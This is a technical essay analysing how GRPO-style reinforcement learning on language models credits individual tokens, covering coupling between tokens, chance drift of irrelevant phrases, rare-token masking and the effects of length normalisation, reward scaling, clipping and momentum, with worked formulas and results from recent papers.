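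Their cancellation hypothesis is that coupling gives individual tokens more sensible credit than the single weight per response would suggest. Let $m_i$ measure how strongly response $i$ pushes the parameters in some direction. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero,

$$\sum_i A_i m_i = \sum_i A_i (m_i-\bar m).$$

The group baseline cancels any push common to all the responses, but not a push that is stronger in the successes. This is the covariance rule applied to directions in parameter space instead of features. A feature can still gain through a shared disposition. In the one-parameter example, A responses push $\theta$ up and succeed more often, so the update raises $\theta$, which also makes the phrase more likely.

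A further comparison supports the hypothesis. Cheng and colleagues ran a normal GRPO update and an update that used only the successes, both from the same checkpoint and batch. The successes-only update mainly boosted template and formatting tokens, whereas GRPO shifted the boost towards nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that connect steps of reasoning.

They also estimated how useful individual tokens were by sampling 256 continuations from just after each token and 256 from just before it. They divided the difference in success rate by one minus the token's probability, which compares the token with its alternatives. The result is the conditional advantage on a different scale. On average, boosted tokens had higher values than suppressed ones, in both failed and successful responses. The gap grew with batch size and the number of responses per prompt, and it shrank or reversed when successes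 were very rare or nearly universal. But the gaps were on the order of thousandths, so many boosted tokens could still have been incidental.

Finally, Cheng and colleagues made two changes to batching. Common software splits a large batch at random into smaller ones, so responses to the same prompt can end up in different updates. The first change kept these responses together. The second delayed each update until the batch contained enough successes and enough failures.

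| Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 37.8% | 31.9% | 49.1% |
| Responses to each prompt kept together | 42.3% | 33.7% | 50.2% |
| Successes and failures balanced | 40.5% | 35.5% | 50.1% |
| Both changes | 45.0% | 36.1% | 50.8% |

(The paper gives 42.4% for the first model with balanced batches, but its six scores average 40.5%.)

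The largest gains came from the model whose ordinary training run collapsed. Splitting a group at random doesn't change the first update on average, since each response keeps the advantage calculated from its full group. But it does make that update noisier, and later batches update a model that has already changed. The gains may therefore come from steadier training in general, with no special benefit for useful tokens.

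### A boost in the batch is not a gain in new responses

Cheng and colleagues measured changes in probability on the same responses they used for the update, which makes it hard to infer what the model will write next.

Take the easy prompt again, where the model succeeds 80% of the time and writes a phrase in 90% of its responses, whether or not they succeed. Suppose an update uses one response and raw rewards of 1 and 0. It changes the phrase's logit by $\eta\,r\,(f-q)$. The log-probability of the choice that this response made, either to include the phrase or to omit it, then changes by about

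$$(f-q)\times\eta\,r\,(f-q) = \eta\,r\,(f-q)^2.$$

This is never negative, and its average is 0.8 × 0.09η = 0.072η. The choice therefore appears to gain every time the response succeeds, if we measure the change on the sampled response itself. Yet the earlier calculation for this prompt showed that the phrase's expected change in new responses is zero. In a batch of $N$ responses, each response still affects itself, but only $1/N$ as much. Tokens in the same response also share an advantage, so coupling between them can add to the effect.

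The comparison with successes-only training has the same problem. Leaving out the failures is equivalent to using raw rewards, apart from a scaling factor for each group. With large groups, and ignoring clipping and Adam's rescaling, the average update for each prompt therefore points in the same direction as GRPO's. A template token that gains nothing on average under GRPO would also gain nothing on average under successes-only training. The large boost that Cheng and colleagues found for template tokens probably reflects how closely an update without negative weights fits its own batch. Estimating the expected gain requires responses that were not used in the update.

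### How useful steps lose probability

Coupling can also weaken steps that help. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) used mathematics questions on which a model's eight responses included both successes and failures. For each question, they applied a single GRPO update, measured the change in the log-probability of the correct responses, and reset the model. On many questions the correct responses barely gained, and on some they became less likely. The researchers call this lazy likelihood displacement. Removing the negative weights on failed responses usually made the gains much larger, which suggests that these weights are the main cause.

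These measurements also used the sampled responses, but here the self-term strengthens the finding. The self-term always raises the probability of a correct response, so if that probability fell, coupling with other responses outweighed the self-term.

The effect was strongest when the failed responses were nearly right. One question was how many odd primes are below 30. A failed response listed the primes correctly but left out 29 at the end, giving 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised the whole response, including the primes it had listed correctly.

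Such a penalty could cancel in principle, but it may not if the model gave the step a lower probability in the failed responses. Suppose all eight responses in the group with three successes and five failures contain the same correct step. The GRPO weights on it sum to 3 × 1.291 − 5 × 0.775, which is zero apart from rounding. If the lower probability makes the failed responses' gradients overlap with the step 20% more than those of the successes, the total is instead 3.87 − 1.2 × 3.87, or about −0.77, and the step loses probability in that update.

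Deng, Ren and colleagues derived a score for this imbalance from the final layer. Depending on the model, five or six of the ten questions with the highest scores were also among the ten where the correct responses gained least, while chance would give about two. They then removed or reduced the penalty on the tokens in failed responses that overlapped most with correct ones. Average accuracy rose in all five comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points. The largest gain is less impressive than it looks, because it came almost entirely from one benchmark that seems to have only 40 questions, and the model did worse on two of the other four benchmarks.

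In the one model tested, removing every penalty by training only on successes gave an average accuracy of 39.8%, compared with 41.1% for GRPO, even though it generally raised the probability of the sampled correct responses by more. A large rise in those probabilities is therefore not a reliable sign of better learning.

The problem can be worse when models use tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. By step 140 of one run, about 60% of the failed responses began with a search that found the same documents as a successful response. The probability of this first search fell faster than the probability of the next action. Between steps 120 and 140, correct responses lost probability on more than half of the questions tested. The gradients then grew sharply and the run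 collapsed.

Adding a penalty for lowering the probability of responses with non-negative advantages prevented the collapse in all four models tested. With the penalty, a 7-billion-parameter model reached an average score of 0.480, compared with 0.350 for the best checkpoint of ordinary GRPO. These results support the paper's explanation, although a penalty that limits changes to the model might also stabilise training for other reasons.

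Useless features can gain from this process. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained agents on household and online shopping tasks, where successful and failed attempts had very similar internal representations. During some periods of training, valid attempts became less likely and the models' choices became more random. Repeated sentences and invented product details then became more common. Some attempts with these features still succeeded, and the features often persisted after the randomness subsided.

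By this account, a repeated sentence with no advantage of its own first becomes more common because better text has lost probability. Rewards for successful attempts that contain the sentence can then keep it common. As this explanation predicts, an extra objective that trained the model to represent successes and failures differently reduced the repetition.

### Can tone or persona spread?

A tone or persona shows up in many different words. If only identical, low-confidence tokens were coupled, reinforcing a correct solution might make particular words more common but would have little effect on the model's general manner.

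The evidence for sparse coupling doesn't rule out broader effects, because weak overlaps can add up. A thousand overlaps of the same sign, each a thousandth as large as the overlap with an identical token, would together have as much effect as that one overlap. Overlaps with random tokens would mostly cancel, but overlaps among words that express the same tone may not. The final layer also doesn't account for the whole update. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, updating that layer alone moved tokens in the same direction as a full update only about 70% of the time. Li, Im and Li derive a second term for the overlap through the rest of the network, where a persona might have much of its effect.

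A verbal habit can spread beyond the prompts that reward it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's mentions of goblins and gremlins to the training of its "Nerdy" personality. The reward for that personality tended to give higher scores to responses with these words, but it applied only when the prompt selected the personality. As mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

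A shared parameter would produce this pattern. Adding a fixed amount to a rare word's logit multiplies its frequency by about the same factor however rare the word was, so the absolute rates can remain far apart. When people used ChatGPT, Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the others. OpenAI also found the words in data for later supervised training, so reinforcement learning was probably not the only reason the habit grew from one model to the next. Because the habit consists of a few specific words, coupling between identical tokens could explain it.

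Broader traits can spread too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual training with health conversations that rewarded behaviour such as honesty and caution. The model outperformed a comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. In a related experiment with conversations from many fields, rewarding the beneficial traits improved results on seven of ten evaluations, while rewarding general helpfulness produced no significant improvement on any of them. The spread therefore depended on the reward and not just on the conversation topics.

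In both cases, the reward favoured the feature that spread, so neither shows that a tone can spread when the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

The most direct evidence suggests a small loss when a feature is uncorrelated with success. In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GRPO on school mathematics problems without assigning it a persona. Its score for staying in character on a separate role-playing test fell from 3.19 to 3.06. Personas also did less harm to its mathematics. On a harder set of problems, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 34.0% under the worst of 16 personas and from 46.0% to 49.6% under the best. When they added randomly chosen personas to the training prompts and kept the same reward for correct answers, the role-playing score rose to 3.41.

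The fall of 0.13 is small and is reported without a margin of error. Training on mathematics could have affected role-play only through parameters that the two tasks share, but the affected style may still have been related to success in training. Oh and colleagues suggest that training favours styles in which the model reasons correctly more often. A plain manner may therefore have gained on the mathematics problems through ordinary covariance with success, then spread to role-play.

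## How far can chance alone move a feature?

If a phrase is unrelated to success and shares no parameters with anything useful, its expected update is zero. But a single group will usually make the phrase more or less likely, because in a handful of responses, those with the phrase and those without it rarely succeed at exactly the same rate. The updated model then generates the next group.

### The size of an accidental push

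The average of weight times feature in one group was

$$\hat C = \frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-\bar r)\,f_i.$$

Hold the rewards fixed for a moment. If the phrase is independent of reward, each $f_i$ is a separate random draw with variance $q(1-q)$, so

$$\text{Var}(\hat C \mid r_1,\dots,r_G) = \frac{q(1-q)}{G^2}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

With success rate $p$, the sum of squares averages $(G-1)\,p(1-p)$. This follows from a result by Mishra and colleagues, who show that subtracting the group mean leaves each response with $(G-1)/G$ of the reward's variance. Because the weights sum to zero, $\hat C$ averages zero for any set of rewards, and differences between sets of rewards add no further variance. The result is

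$$\text{Var}(\hat C) = p(1-p)\,q(1-q)\,\frac{G-1}{G^2}.$$

For groups of eight with $p = q = 0.5$, the push on a useless phrase has a standard deviation of 0.083. The stock phrase in the running example has an expected push of 0.105 in groups of the same size, so a single group is weak evidence of which kind a phrase is. About 12% of groups push a useless phrase up by at least 0.105, and about 7% push the stock phrase down.

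Averaging over 128 independent prompts reduces the standard deviation to 0.007. If the running example's pattern held on all of them, its phrase would still average 0.105, or about 14 standard deviations.

This averaging works much less well for rare phrases. The table gives the noise for phrases that are independent of success, in a batch of 128 groups of eight with a 50% success rate:

| Share of responses with the phrase | Standard deviation of the push | Relative to the phrase's frequency |
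|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0073 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.0015 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 46% |

Multiplying by the step size $\eta$ gives the change in the idealised step. The rarest phrase appears about once per batch of 1,024 responses, and 36% of batches don't contain it. When it appears, its update depends on whether the one or two responses that contain it happened to succeed.

A phrase that makes sense on only a few prompts has a similar problem. If it can occur on just two of the 128 prompts, the other 126 groups contain no information about it. The noise averaged over those two prompts is 0.058, more than half of the running example's signal.

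Finally, a model uses many phrases, so some will move far by chance. Among 10,000 independent useless phrases that each appear in half of the responses, the largest push in one batch would typically be about 0.028, nearly four standard deviations. Someone who searches a training log for the phrases that rose most will therefore find some that look significant even if only chance moved them.

### A group with one success

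On hard prompts, most of the noise comes from single responses. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, 83% of its mixed groups of eight contain exactly one success. GRPO gives that response a weight of $\sqrt7 \approx 2.65$ and each failure about −0.38. Each feature of the successful response therefore receives +2.65, minus 0.38 for every failure that shares it. The total is zero for a feature found in all eight responses and +2.65 for a feature found only in the success.

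If a phrase appears in 1% of responses regardless of success, then across 100 groups with one success and seven failures each, it appears on average in one successful response and seven failed ones. The one large gain and seven small losses cancel on average, because 7 × 0.378 = 2.65. But a run may need about a hundred such groups before the first gain, and several hundred before the gains and losses come close to balancing.

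For features unrelated to success, Wang and colleagues' objection to such large weights is about noise. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the squared weights in every mixed group sum to $G$, so a group with one success contributes as much variance as an evenly split one. Without the division, it would contribute less than half as much.

### What larger groups can do

Zhou and colleagues used the pairwise form of the gradient to analyse its error as a whole. Their formula was approximate in its last term, and Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give an exact version. With $B$ prompts, $G$ responses to each and leave-one-out baselines, the mean squared error of the gradient is

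$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}.$$

Here $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts. The $c_2$ term is the noise that would remain if the algorithm used each prompt's true success rate, and the $c_3$ term is the noise added by estimating that rate from the group.

The formula agrees with the variance derived above. For a phrase that is independent of success on every prompt, the true gradient is always zero, so $c_1 = 0$. If $p$ and $q$ are the same on every prompt, $c_2$ and $c_3$ both equal $p(1-p)q(1-q)$, and the error becomes

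$$\frac{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}{B(G-1)} = \frac{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}{N}\times\frac{G}{G-1},$$

where $N = BG$ is the total number of responses. With $N$ fixed, the last factor is 2 for pairs, 1.14 for groups of eight and 1.02 for groups of 64. Larger groups therefore do little to reduce accidental pushes if the developer pays for them by sampling fewer prompts.

The useful part of the gradient does differ between prompts, so training also needs variety. For a fixed number of responses, the error is smallest when $G = 1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. Gong and colleagues estimated this ratio for Qwen models partway through training. The last two columns below follow from their estimates:

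| Training task | $c_3/c_1$ | Best group size | Share of error from sampling responses, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 7 | 4 | 51% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6 | 80% |
| Prime factorisation | 41 | 7 | 86% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 291 | 18 | 98% |
| DAPO-Math-17k (harder mathematics) | 507 | 24 | 99% |

On the two standard mathematics datasets, almost all of the error comes from which responses the model happened to write rather than which prompts were in the batch. This comparison doesn't show how large the error is relative to the true gradient.

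Training results are consistent with the formula but are a weak test of it. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with 1,024 responses per step and six group sizes from 4 to 128. Groups of 32 gave the best accuracy at all but the earliest checkpoint, and groups of 16 sometimes came very close. The formula's estimate of 18 lies between these sizes. But with five runs per size, most differences were not statistically significant.

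Zhou and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one. With a constant learning rate, part of this bound is proportional to the gradient's error and does not shrink with more training, so extra steps alone may not remove the effects of noise.

### Drift over many steps

Suppose a phrase's expected change is exactly zero at every step. Let $\Delta$ be the actual change in its frequency $q$. Then

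$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q+\Delta)(1-q-\Delta)\big] = q(1-q) - \text{Var}(\Delta).$$

The quantity $q(1-q)$ is half the chance that two sampled responses differ in whether they contain the phrase. It falls on average at every step, although chance does not systematically make the phrase more or less common. By the same reasoning, chance lowers entropy on average even under random rewards.

Biologists call the equivalent process in populations genetic drift. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, apply the idea to GRPO and show that the random fluctuations shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt G$ and vanish as a phrase's frequency approaches 0 or 1. A phrase that reaches either extreme stays there. Because the average frequency across runs never changes, a phrase that starts in 30% of responses would eventually become universal in 30% of runs and disappear in the other 70%. Runs with different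 random seeds should therefore end up with different phrases, and an odd pattern in one trained model, even nonsense text, could have spread by chance.

Drift can be very slow. In the idealised step with $\eta = 0.1$, groups of eight and a 50% success rate, $q(1-q)$ takes about 2,500 steps to halve if each step uses one prompt, and about 320,000 if each step averages over 128 prompts. Increasing $\eta$ tenfold would make drift a hundred times faster.

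A real correlation with success usually moves a feature further than chance does. Over $T$ steps, the typical chance movement grows with $\sqrt T$, while a systematic gain grows with $T$. For a phrase that appears in half of the responses and goes with a success rate one percentage point higher, the systematic gain overtakes the typical chance movement after about 1,400 steps with one group per step, or 11 steps with 128 groups. These numbers don't depend on the step size. So if a common phrase rises steadily in a run with large batches, a weak correlation or a shared parameter is a more likely cause than drift.

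An experiment by Rad and colleagues supports this comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight responses per problem, and corrupted the grader at random. In one condition, the grader accepted correct and incorrect programs equally often, so correctness was unrelated to reward. Accuracy on new problems rose by 0.6 percentage points from about 13%. In another condition, the grader accepted 60% of incorrect programs and 50% of correct ones, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. The ten-point gap in acceptance rates therefore changed accuracy far more than chance did over the same 1,410 steps. These figures are averages over five runs and many problems, so chance movements in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

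### When early luck reinforces itself

Theorists disagree about whether updates are neutral between correct responses that differ only in an irrelevant way. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, find that GRPO preserves the ratio between any two correct responses on average. Only noise changes the ratio, until a few responses have taken over. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, find that the more common response tends to gain. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two correct responses, the expected change in the logarithm of their ratio is

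$$\eta\,A^+\,G\,\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big),$$

where $A^+$ is the weight of a success.

The disagreement comes from the type of gradient. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use the natural gradient, which is neutral between equally rewarded responses. Lochab and colleagues use the ordinary gradient on a table of scores, where a correct response's score rises each time the model samples it. In their simulation with three correct outputs, when all outputs started with equal probability, sampling noise put one correct output slightly ahead, and training amplified its lead until it dominated. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that this kind of collapse happens with probability 1 in a similar model, given small enough steps and no KL penalty.

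These results describe competition among correct responses, but a harmless phrase also occurs in failures. Consider a table with four kinds of response, correct or incorrect and with or without the phrase, where the phrase has frequency $q$ in both correct and incorrect responses. The ordinary-gradient rule $\Delta q \approx \eta\,\text{Cov}(f, \pi A)$ then gives

$$\Delta q \approx \eta\,p(1-p)(2p-1)\,q(1-q)(2q-1).$$

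Updates from successes favour the more common version of a phrase, and updates from failures favour the rarer one. The two effects cancel when the success rate is 50%. At higher success rates, a phrase that chance has carried into more than half of responses tends to keep spreading, while at lower rates it tends to fall back. Rad and colleagues derive the same asymmetry for larger sets of possible responses, where probability concentrates on one correct answer but spreads out among the wrong ones.

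The effect is weak in this example. With a 90% success rate and the phrase at 60%, the gain is about 0.0035η per step, compared with 0.12η for the stock phrase in the idealised running example. The effect would disappear if the phrase had its own logit, since the expected change in that logit is zero when success rates are equal. The phrase's frequency could still wander close to 0 or 100%, where it moves very slowly, but it would never get permanently stuck. Real networks probably behave like a mixture of these two cases.

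A KL penalty works against drift of either kind. Rad and colleagues show that when the reward carries no information, the penalty pulls a feature's frequency back towards its value in the reference model.

### How a lucky phrase can become useful

Drift can also give a phrase a real connection with success. Suppose a model chooses strategy A half the time, whether or not it opens its response with the phrase. The phrase's covariance with success is then zero. Now suppose that, by chance, the phrase has come to appear in 80% of responses.

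Training will improve the choice of strategy after both openings, but it will see four times as many examples of the common one. If each opening has its own strategy logit, a plain gradient step raises the logit after the phrase by 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.6η = 0.12η, and the logit after the other opening by only 0.03η. If the phrase stays at 80%, then after 100 steps of size 0.1:

| | After the phrase | Without the phrase |
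|---|---|---|
| Share of responses reaching this point | 80% | 20% |
| Share of strategy A | 75% | 57% |
| Success rate | 65% | 54% |

The phrase now has a positive conditional advantage, and its covariance with success is about 0.017. Training will therefore reinforce it, even though it first became common by chance. In another run, the other opening might have become common instead and gained the same advantage.

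This depends on how much the model learns separately after each opening. If the two openings share the parameters that choose a strategy, practice after one also improves performance after the other, and little or no gap appears. None of the drift experiments described here tracked a phrase from an accidental rise to a later advantage, so this remains a prediction.

### Are rare tokens a special danger?

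In *STAPO*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) argue that a tiny share of tokens causes much of the instability in this kind of training. They call a token spurious if it contributes almost nothing to a correct outcome but receives a disproportionately large positive update because the whole response shares one reward. In one of their examples, the model was introducing a variable $n$ and would normally have continued with "be" or "denotes". Instead, it sampled a token with a probability of 0.0003%, and the response still reached the right answer.

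The method removes tokens from the update if they appear in a successful response and had a very low probability (below 0.2% in the best setting) at a point where the model was confident about what to write. It does not measure how much a token contributes. The removed tokens made up about 0.01% of all tokens for most of training, with a brief peak near 0.03% in the largest model.

Part of the argument concerns the size of the updates. For a token with probability $\pi$ and weight $w$, the squared length of the gradient with respect to the logits is

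$$w^2\Big(1-2\pi+\sum_v \pi_v^2\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is close to $2w^2$ if the model was almost certain of some other token, and close to zero if it was almost certain of the token it wrote. In the training data, the average gradient norm was 1.436 for the suspect kind of token and 1.230 for fairly probable tokens at uncertain points, a difference of 16.7%. Confident, probable tokens averaged 1.296, though by the formula they should be near zero, so these averages must measure something else. In any case, a 16.7% larger gradient on one token in ten thousand is too little to dominate an update by size alone.

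A rare token can get a large push when it appears in a success, but its average push is zero if it makes no difference to success and negative if it is a slip that makes success less likely. The large positive updates are therefore mostly variance, unless success is more likely with the token.

Removing only the positive updates changes the average as well as the variance. Let $V_1$ be the success rate after the token, and let $b$ be the success rate after the alternatives, which is also approximately the baseline. Without the mask, the expected push on the token's logit is about $\pi(V_1-b)$. With it, only the failures count, and the push becomes about

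$$-\pi\,(1-V_1)\,b.$$

The masked version's average push on an affected token is never positive, even when the token helps. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of writing "Wait" at a given point, and doing so would raise its success rate from 50% to 90%. Ordinary training pushes the word up by 0.0004 on average, while the masked version pushes it down by 0.00005. The tokens that the method removed most often include "Wait", "But", "Since" and individual digits.

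The mask nevertheless improved results. Liu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 base model on mathematics problems and compared their method with GRPO, with training on only the 20% most uncertain tokens, and with JustRL, whose objective they had modified by adding the mask. Each cell gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, first with ordinary sampling and then with sampling that favours likely tokens and excludes the least likely:

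| Method | 1.7 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.5% / 31.1% | 56.2% / 55.3% | 60.7% / 60.8% |
| Top 20% by uncertainty | 33.6% / 33.1% | 57.6% / 57.8% | 60.8% / 64.9% |
| JustRL | 29.2% / 34.9% | 50.7% / 56.1% | 55.7% / 67.1% |
| STAPO | 38.2% / 36.7% | 58.8% / 59.9% | 64.4% / 68.7% |

The paper's headline gain of 7.13% is the average relative improvement over the best rival at each size with ordinary sampling, or about 3.1 percentage points. With restricted sampling, the gain is about 1.8 points.

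The comparison with JustRL is the most informative because the mask is the main difference. STAPO leads by 8 to 9 points with ordinary sampling but only about 1.5 to 4 with restricted sampling. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping unlikely tokens unlikely, which restricted sampling also does. The training curves suggest the same, since entropy often rose sharply under JustRL but stayed stable under STAPO. Reinforcing an unlikely token raises entropy, so a mask that blocks increases in these tokens' probability but allows decreases should hold entropy down, whether or not the tokens are useless.

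Rare tokens are not harmful in general. When Liu and colleagues masked all low-probability tokens, accuracy fell below the best competing method at every model size. Raising the probability threshold from 0.2% to 20% cut the smallest model's score on AIME 2024 from 17.4% to 7.2%. They did not extend the analysis to tokens in failed responses. Masking the same kind of rare token in both successes and failures would help separate the effect of lower variance from the effect of a systematic push against rare tokens.

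## Which details of GRPO stop irrelevant features from cancelling?

Updates to irrelevant features cancel on average under the exact policy gradient, but GRPO as developers usually run it only approximates that gradient. It divides each response's weight by the response's length and by the spread of rewards in the group. It also reuses each batch for several updates, limits how far those updates can move a token's probability, and uses an optimiser that carries earlier gradients forward. Some of these details preserve the cancellation, but others strengthen or weaken irrelevant features on average.

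### Length normalisation

The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens of each response, so each token's weight is the advantage divided by the response's length. Suppose the model in the running example has chosen strategy A, which succeeds 80% of the time against a baseline of 0.5. It then writes either a concise solution of 100 tokens or a padded one of 200, and both succeed equally often. The average advantage is 0.3 in both cases, but the average weight per token is 0.003 in the concise solution and 0.0015 in the padded one. Training therefore favours the concise solution, although the choice between them has a conditional advantage of zero. After strategy B, the average advantage is negative, so training favours padding because it reduces the penalty on each token.

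| Text so far | Average advantage | Weight per token, 100 tokens | Weight per token, 200 tokens | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A (80% success) | +0.3 | +0.003 | +0.0015 | Brevity |
| Strategy B (20% success) | −0.3 | −0.003 | −0.0015 | Padding |

This is a large effect. If the model pads half of its A responses, the push on the logit for brevity is 0.25 × (0.003 − 0.0015), or 0.000375. Two 150-token solutions would produce the same push only if one succeeded 22.5 percentage points more often than the other. The bias shrinks as A replaces B, because the baseline rises towards 80%.

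As long as the two strategies are equally common, the biases cancel across the prompt. The model starts to write shorter responses after A and longer ones after B, but overall it pads as often as before. The biases no longer cancel if length is related to reward, which it often is. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that incorrect responses tended to be longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO.

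Papers disagree about how much this bias matters in practice. *RL in Name Only* (2025) attributes to it much of the growth in response length that other researchers have interpreted as a sign of learning to reason. In its experiments, a simpler training method also produced longer outputs when it trained on both failures and successes. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the bias minor in a single GRPO step, because successes and failures contribute about equally. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses. In GSPO, successes dominate the updates and responses get shorter, which is consistent with the first row of the table.

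Dividing by length also stops the weights on a shared opening from cancelling. Suppose all eight responses in the group with three successes and five failures share an opening phrase, and the successes have 100 tokens and the failures 200. Without the division, the weights on the phrase sum to zero, but with it they sum to 3 × 1.291/100 − 5 × 0.775/200, or about +0.019. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the update to a shared opening depends on this kind of weighted sum, and call the result a systematic bias.

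But a push in one group doesn't always produce a bias across groups. If responses with other openings have the same lengths and success rates, they also get positive weights on average, and the pushes cancel, as they did on the easy prompt with raw rewards. The baseline is still too low, which in Chung and colleagues' bandit experiments made early choices more likely to persist.

Two popular variants of GRPO change the divisor. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so all tokens in a group share the same divisor. Dr. GRPO, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it, drops the division by both length and standard deviation. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), removing these biases makes the gradient noisier.

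### Standard-deviation scaling

When rewards are 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation doesn't stop irrelevant features from cancelling. In large groups, GRPO's push on a feature is proportional to the difference in the feature's frequency between successes and failures. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) derives the same form for groups of any size that contain both successes and failures. If a feature is independent of success, this difference averages to zero regardless of how many successes the group contains.

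With graded rewards, however, a feature can change the spread of rewards without changing their average. Suppose the reward on a coding task is the share of tests that a program passes. A cautious strategy always passes 80% of them, while a risky one passes all of them 80% of the time and none otherwise, so both average 0.8. In a group of two with one response of each kind, the risky one scores 0.2 higher in 80% of cases and 0.8 lower in the other 20%, so without scaling these differences cancel exactly on average.

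Dividing by the standard deviation turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1, whatever the margin. The risky strategy then averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the model uses each strategy half the time, the formulas in *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (Gupta, 2026) give an average update of +0.15 towards the risky strategy, compared with zero when training only subtracts the mean. A stock phrase that usually accompanies the risky strategy would also become more common, even though it has no correlation with reward.

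The distortion can favour a worse option. Gupta calculated the updates when a steady option returns 0.9 and a risky one averages 0.8. With scaling, the average update favoured the risky option in groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the steady one in groups of 32 and 64. Subtracting only the mean favoured the steady option at every group size. Large groups help only if the outcomes are independent. If the training software runs a tool once and gives every response in the group the same cached result, scaling favours the risky option at any group size.

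### Discarding uniform groups

DAPO discards groups in which all responses have the same reward and samples others to replace them. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the remaining groups overstate the model's success rate on hard prompts. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, the average success rate among its mixed groups of eight is about 15%. Before scaling, a failure in such a group has an average weight of about −0.145 and a success about 0.83, compared with −0.05 and 0.95 if the baseline were the true success rate. On easy prompts, the remaining groups understate the success rate, so failures are penalized too little.

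Yang and colleagues use "biased" in their title to refer to this difference among the groups that remain. They state that the error averages to zero over all groups. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of grading errors, repeats the finding without limiting it to the remaining groups, which makes it sound as if GRPO misjudges hard prompts in general.

The bias from filtering out groups does not systematically strengthen or weaken a useless feature. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing, and the decision to discard them depends only on the rewards. In the remaining groups, the feature is still independent of success and the weights still sum to zero. Filtering changes how much each prompt counts, but a feature that cancelled on a given prompt before filtering still cancels on it afterwards.

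### Clipping and momentum over repeated steps

Sampling responses is slow, so developers usually generate a large batch and divide it among several updates. After the first update, the model is no longer the one that wrote the responses. GRPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho$ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model sampled it, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

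usually with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. A token in a successful response stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20%. A token in a failed response stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. The first update on a batch involves no clipping, because every ratio is still 1.

If we treat a phrase that is unrelated to reward as a single choice, clipping pulls it back towards its frequency at the start of the batch. When earlier updates have pushed the phrase above the upper clipping limit, successes that contain it no longer have any effect, while failures that contain it still push it down. Below the lower limit, only successes have an effect, and they push it up.

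The direction of this pull from clipping tends to depend on how common a useless feature already is. For a phrase that starts at 10%, the clipping limits are 12% and 8%. The upper limit is 0.205 away in logits and the lower one is 0.245 away, so random movements of equal size in logits reach the upper limit more often. The phrase is therefore more likely to be pulled down than up. For a phrase that starts at 90%, leaving it out is the rare choice, so the phrase tends to become more common.

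DAPO's developers raised the upper limit for a related reason. They argue that clipping restricts increases in the probability of unlikely tokens too much, in a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the two limits separately under random rewards. Tightening the upper limit lowered entropy, and tightening the lower limit raised it. With both at the usual 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect, and entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models.

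Momentum can carry a token past the limits that clipping is supposed to impose. AdamW's steps follow a running average of recent gradients, and Fontana and colleagues prove that a token therefore keeps moving after clipping has removed its gradient. With the usual setting, each step retains 90% of the previous average. If the gradient vanishes after the first of eight updates, momentum over the other seven adds about 4.7 times the first movement. Momentum alone doesn't push a useless feature in any particular direction, because gradients that cancel still cancel when averaged.

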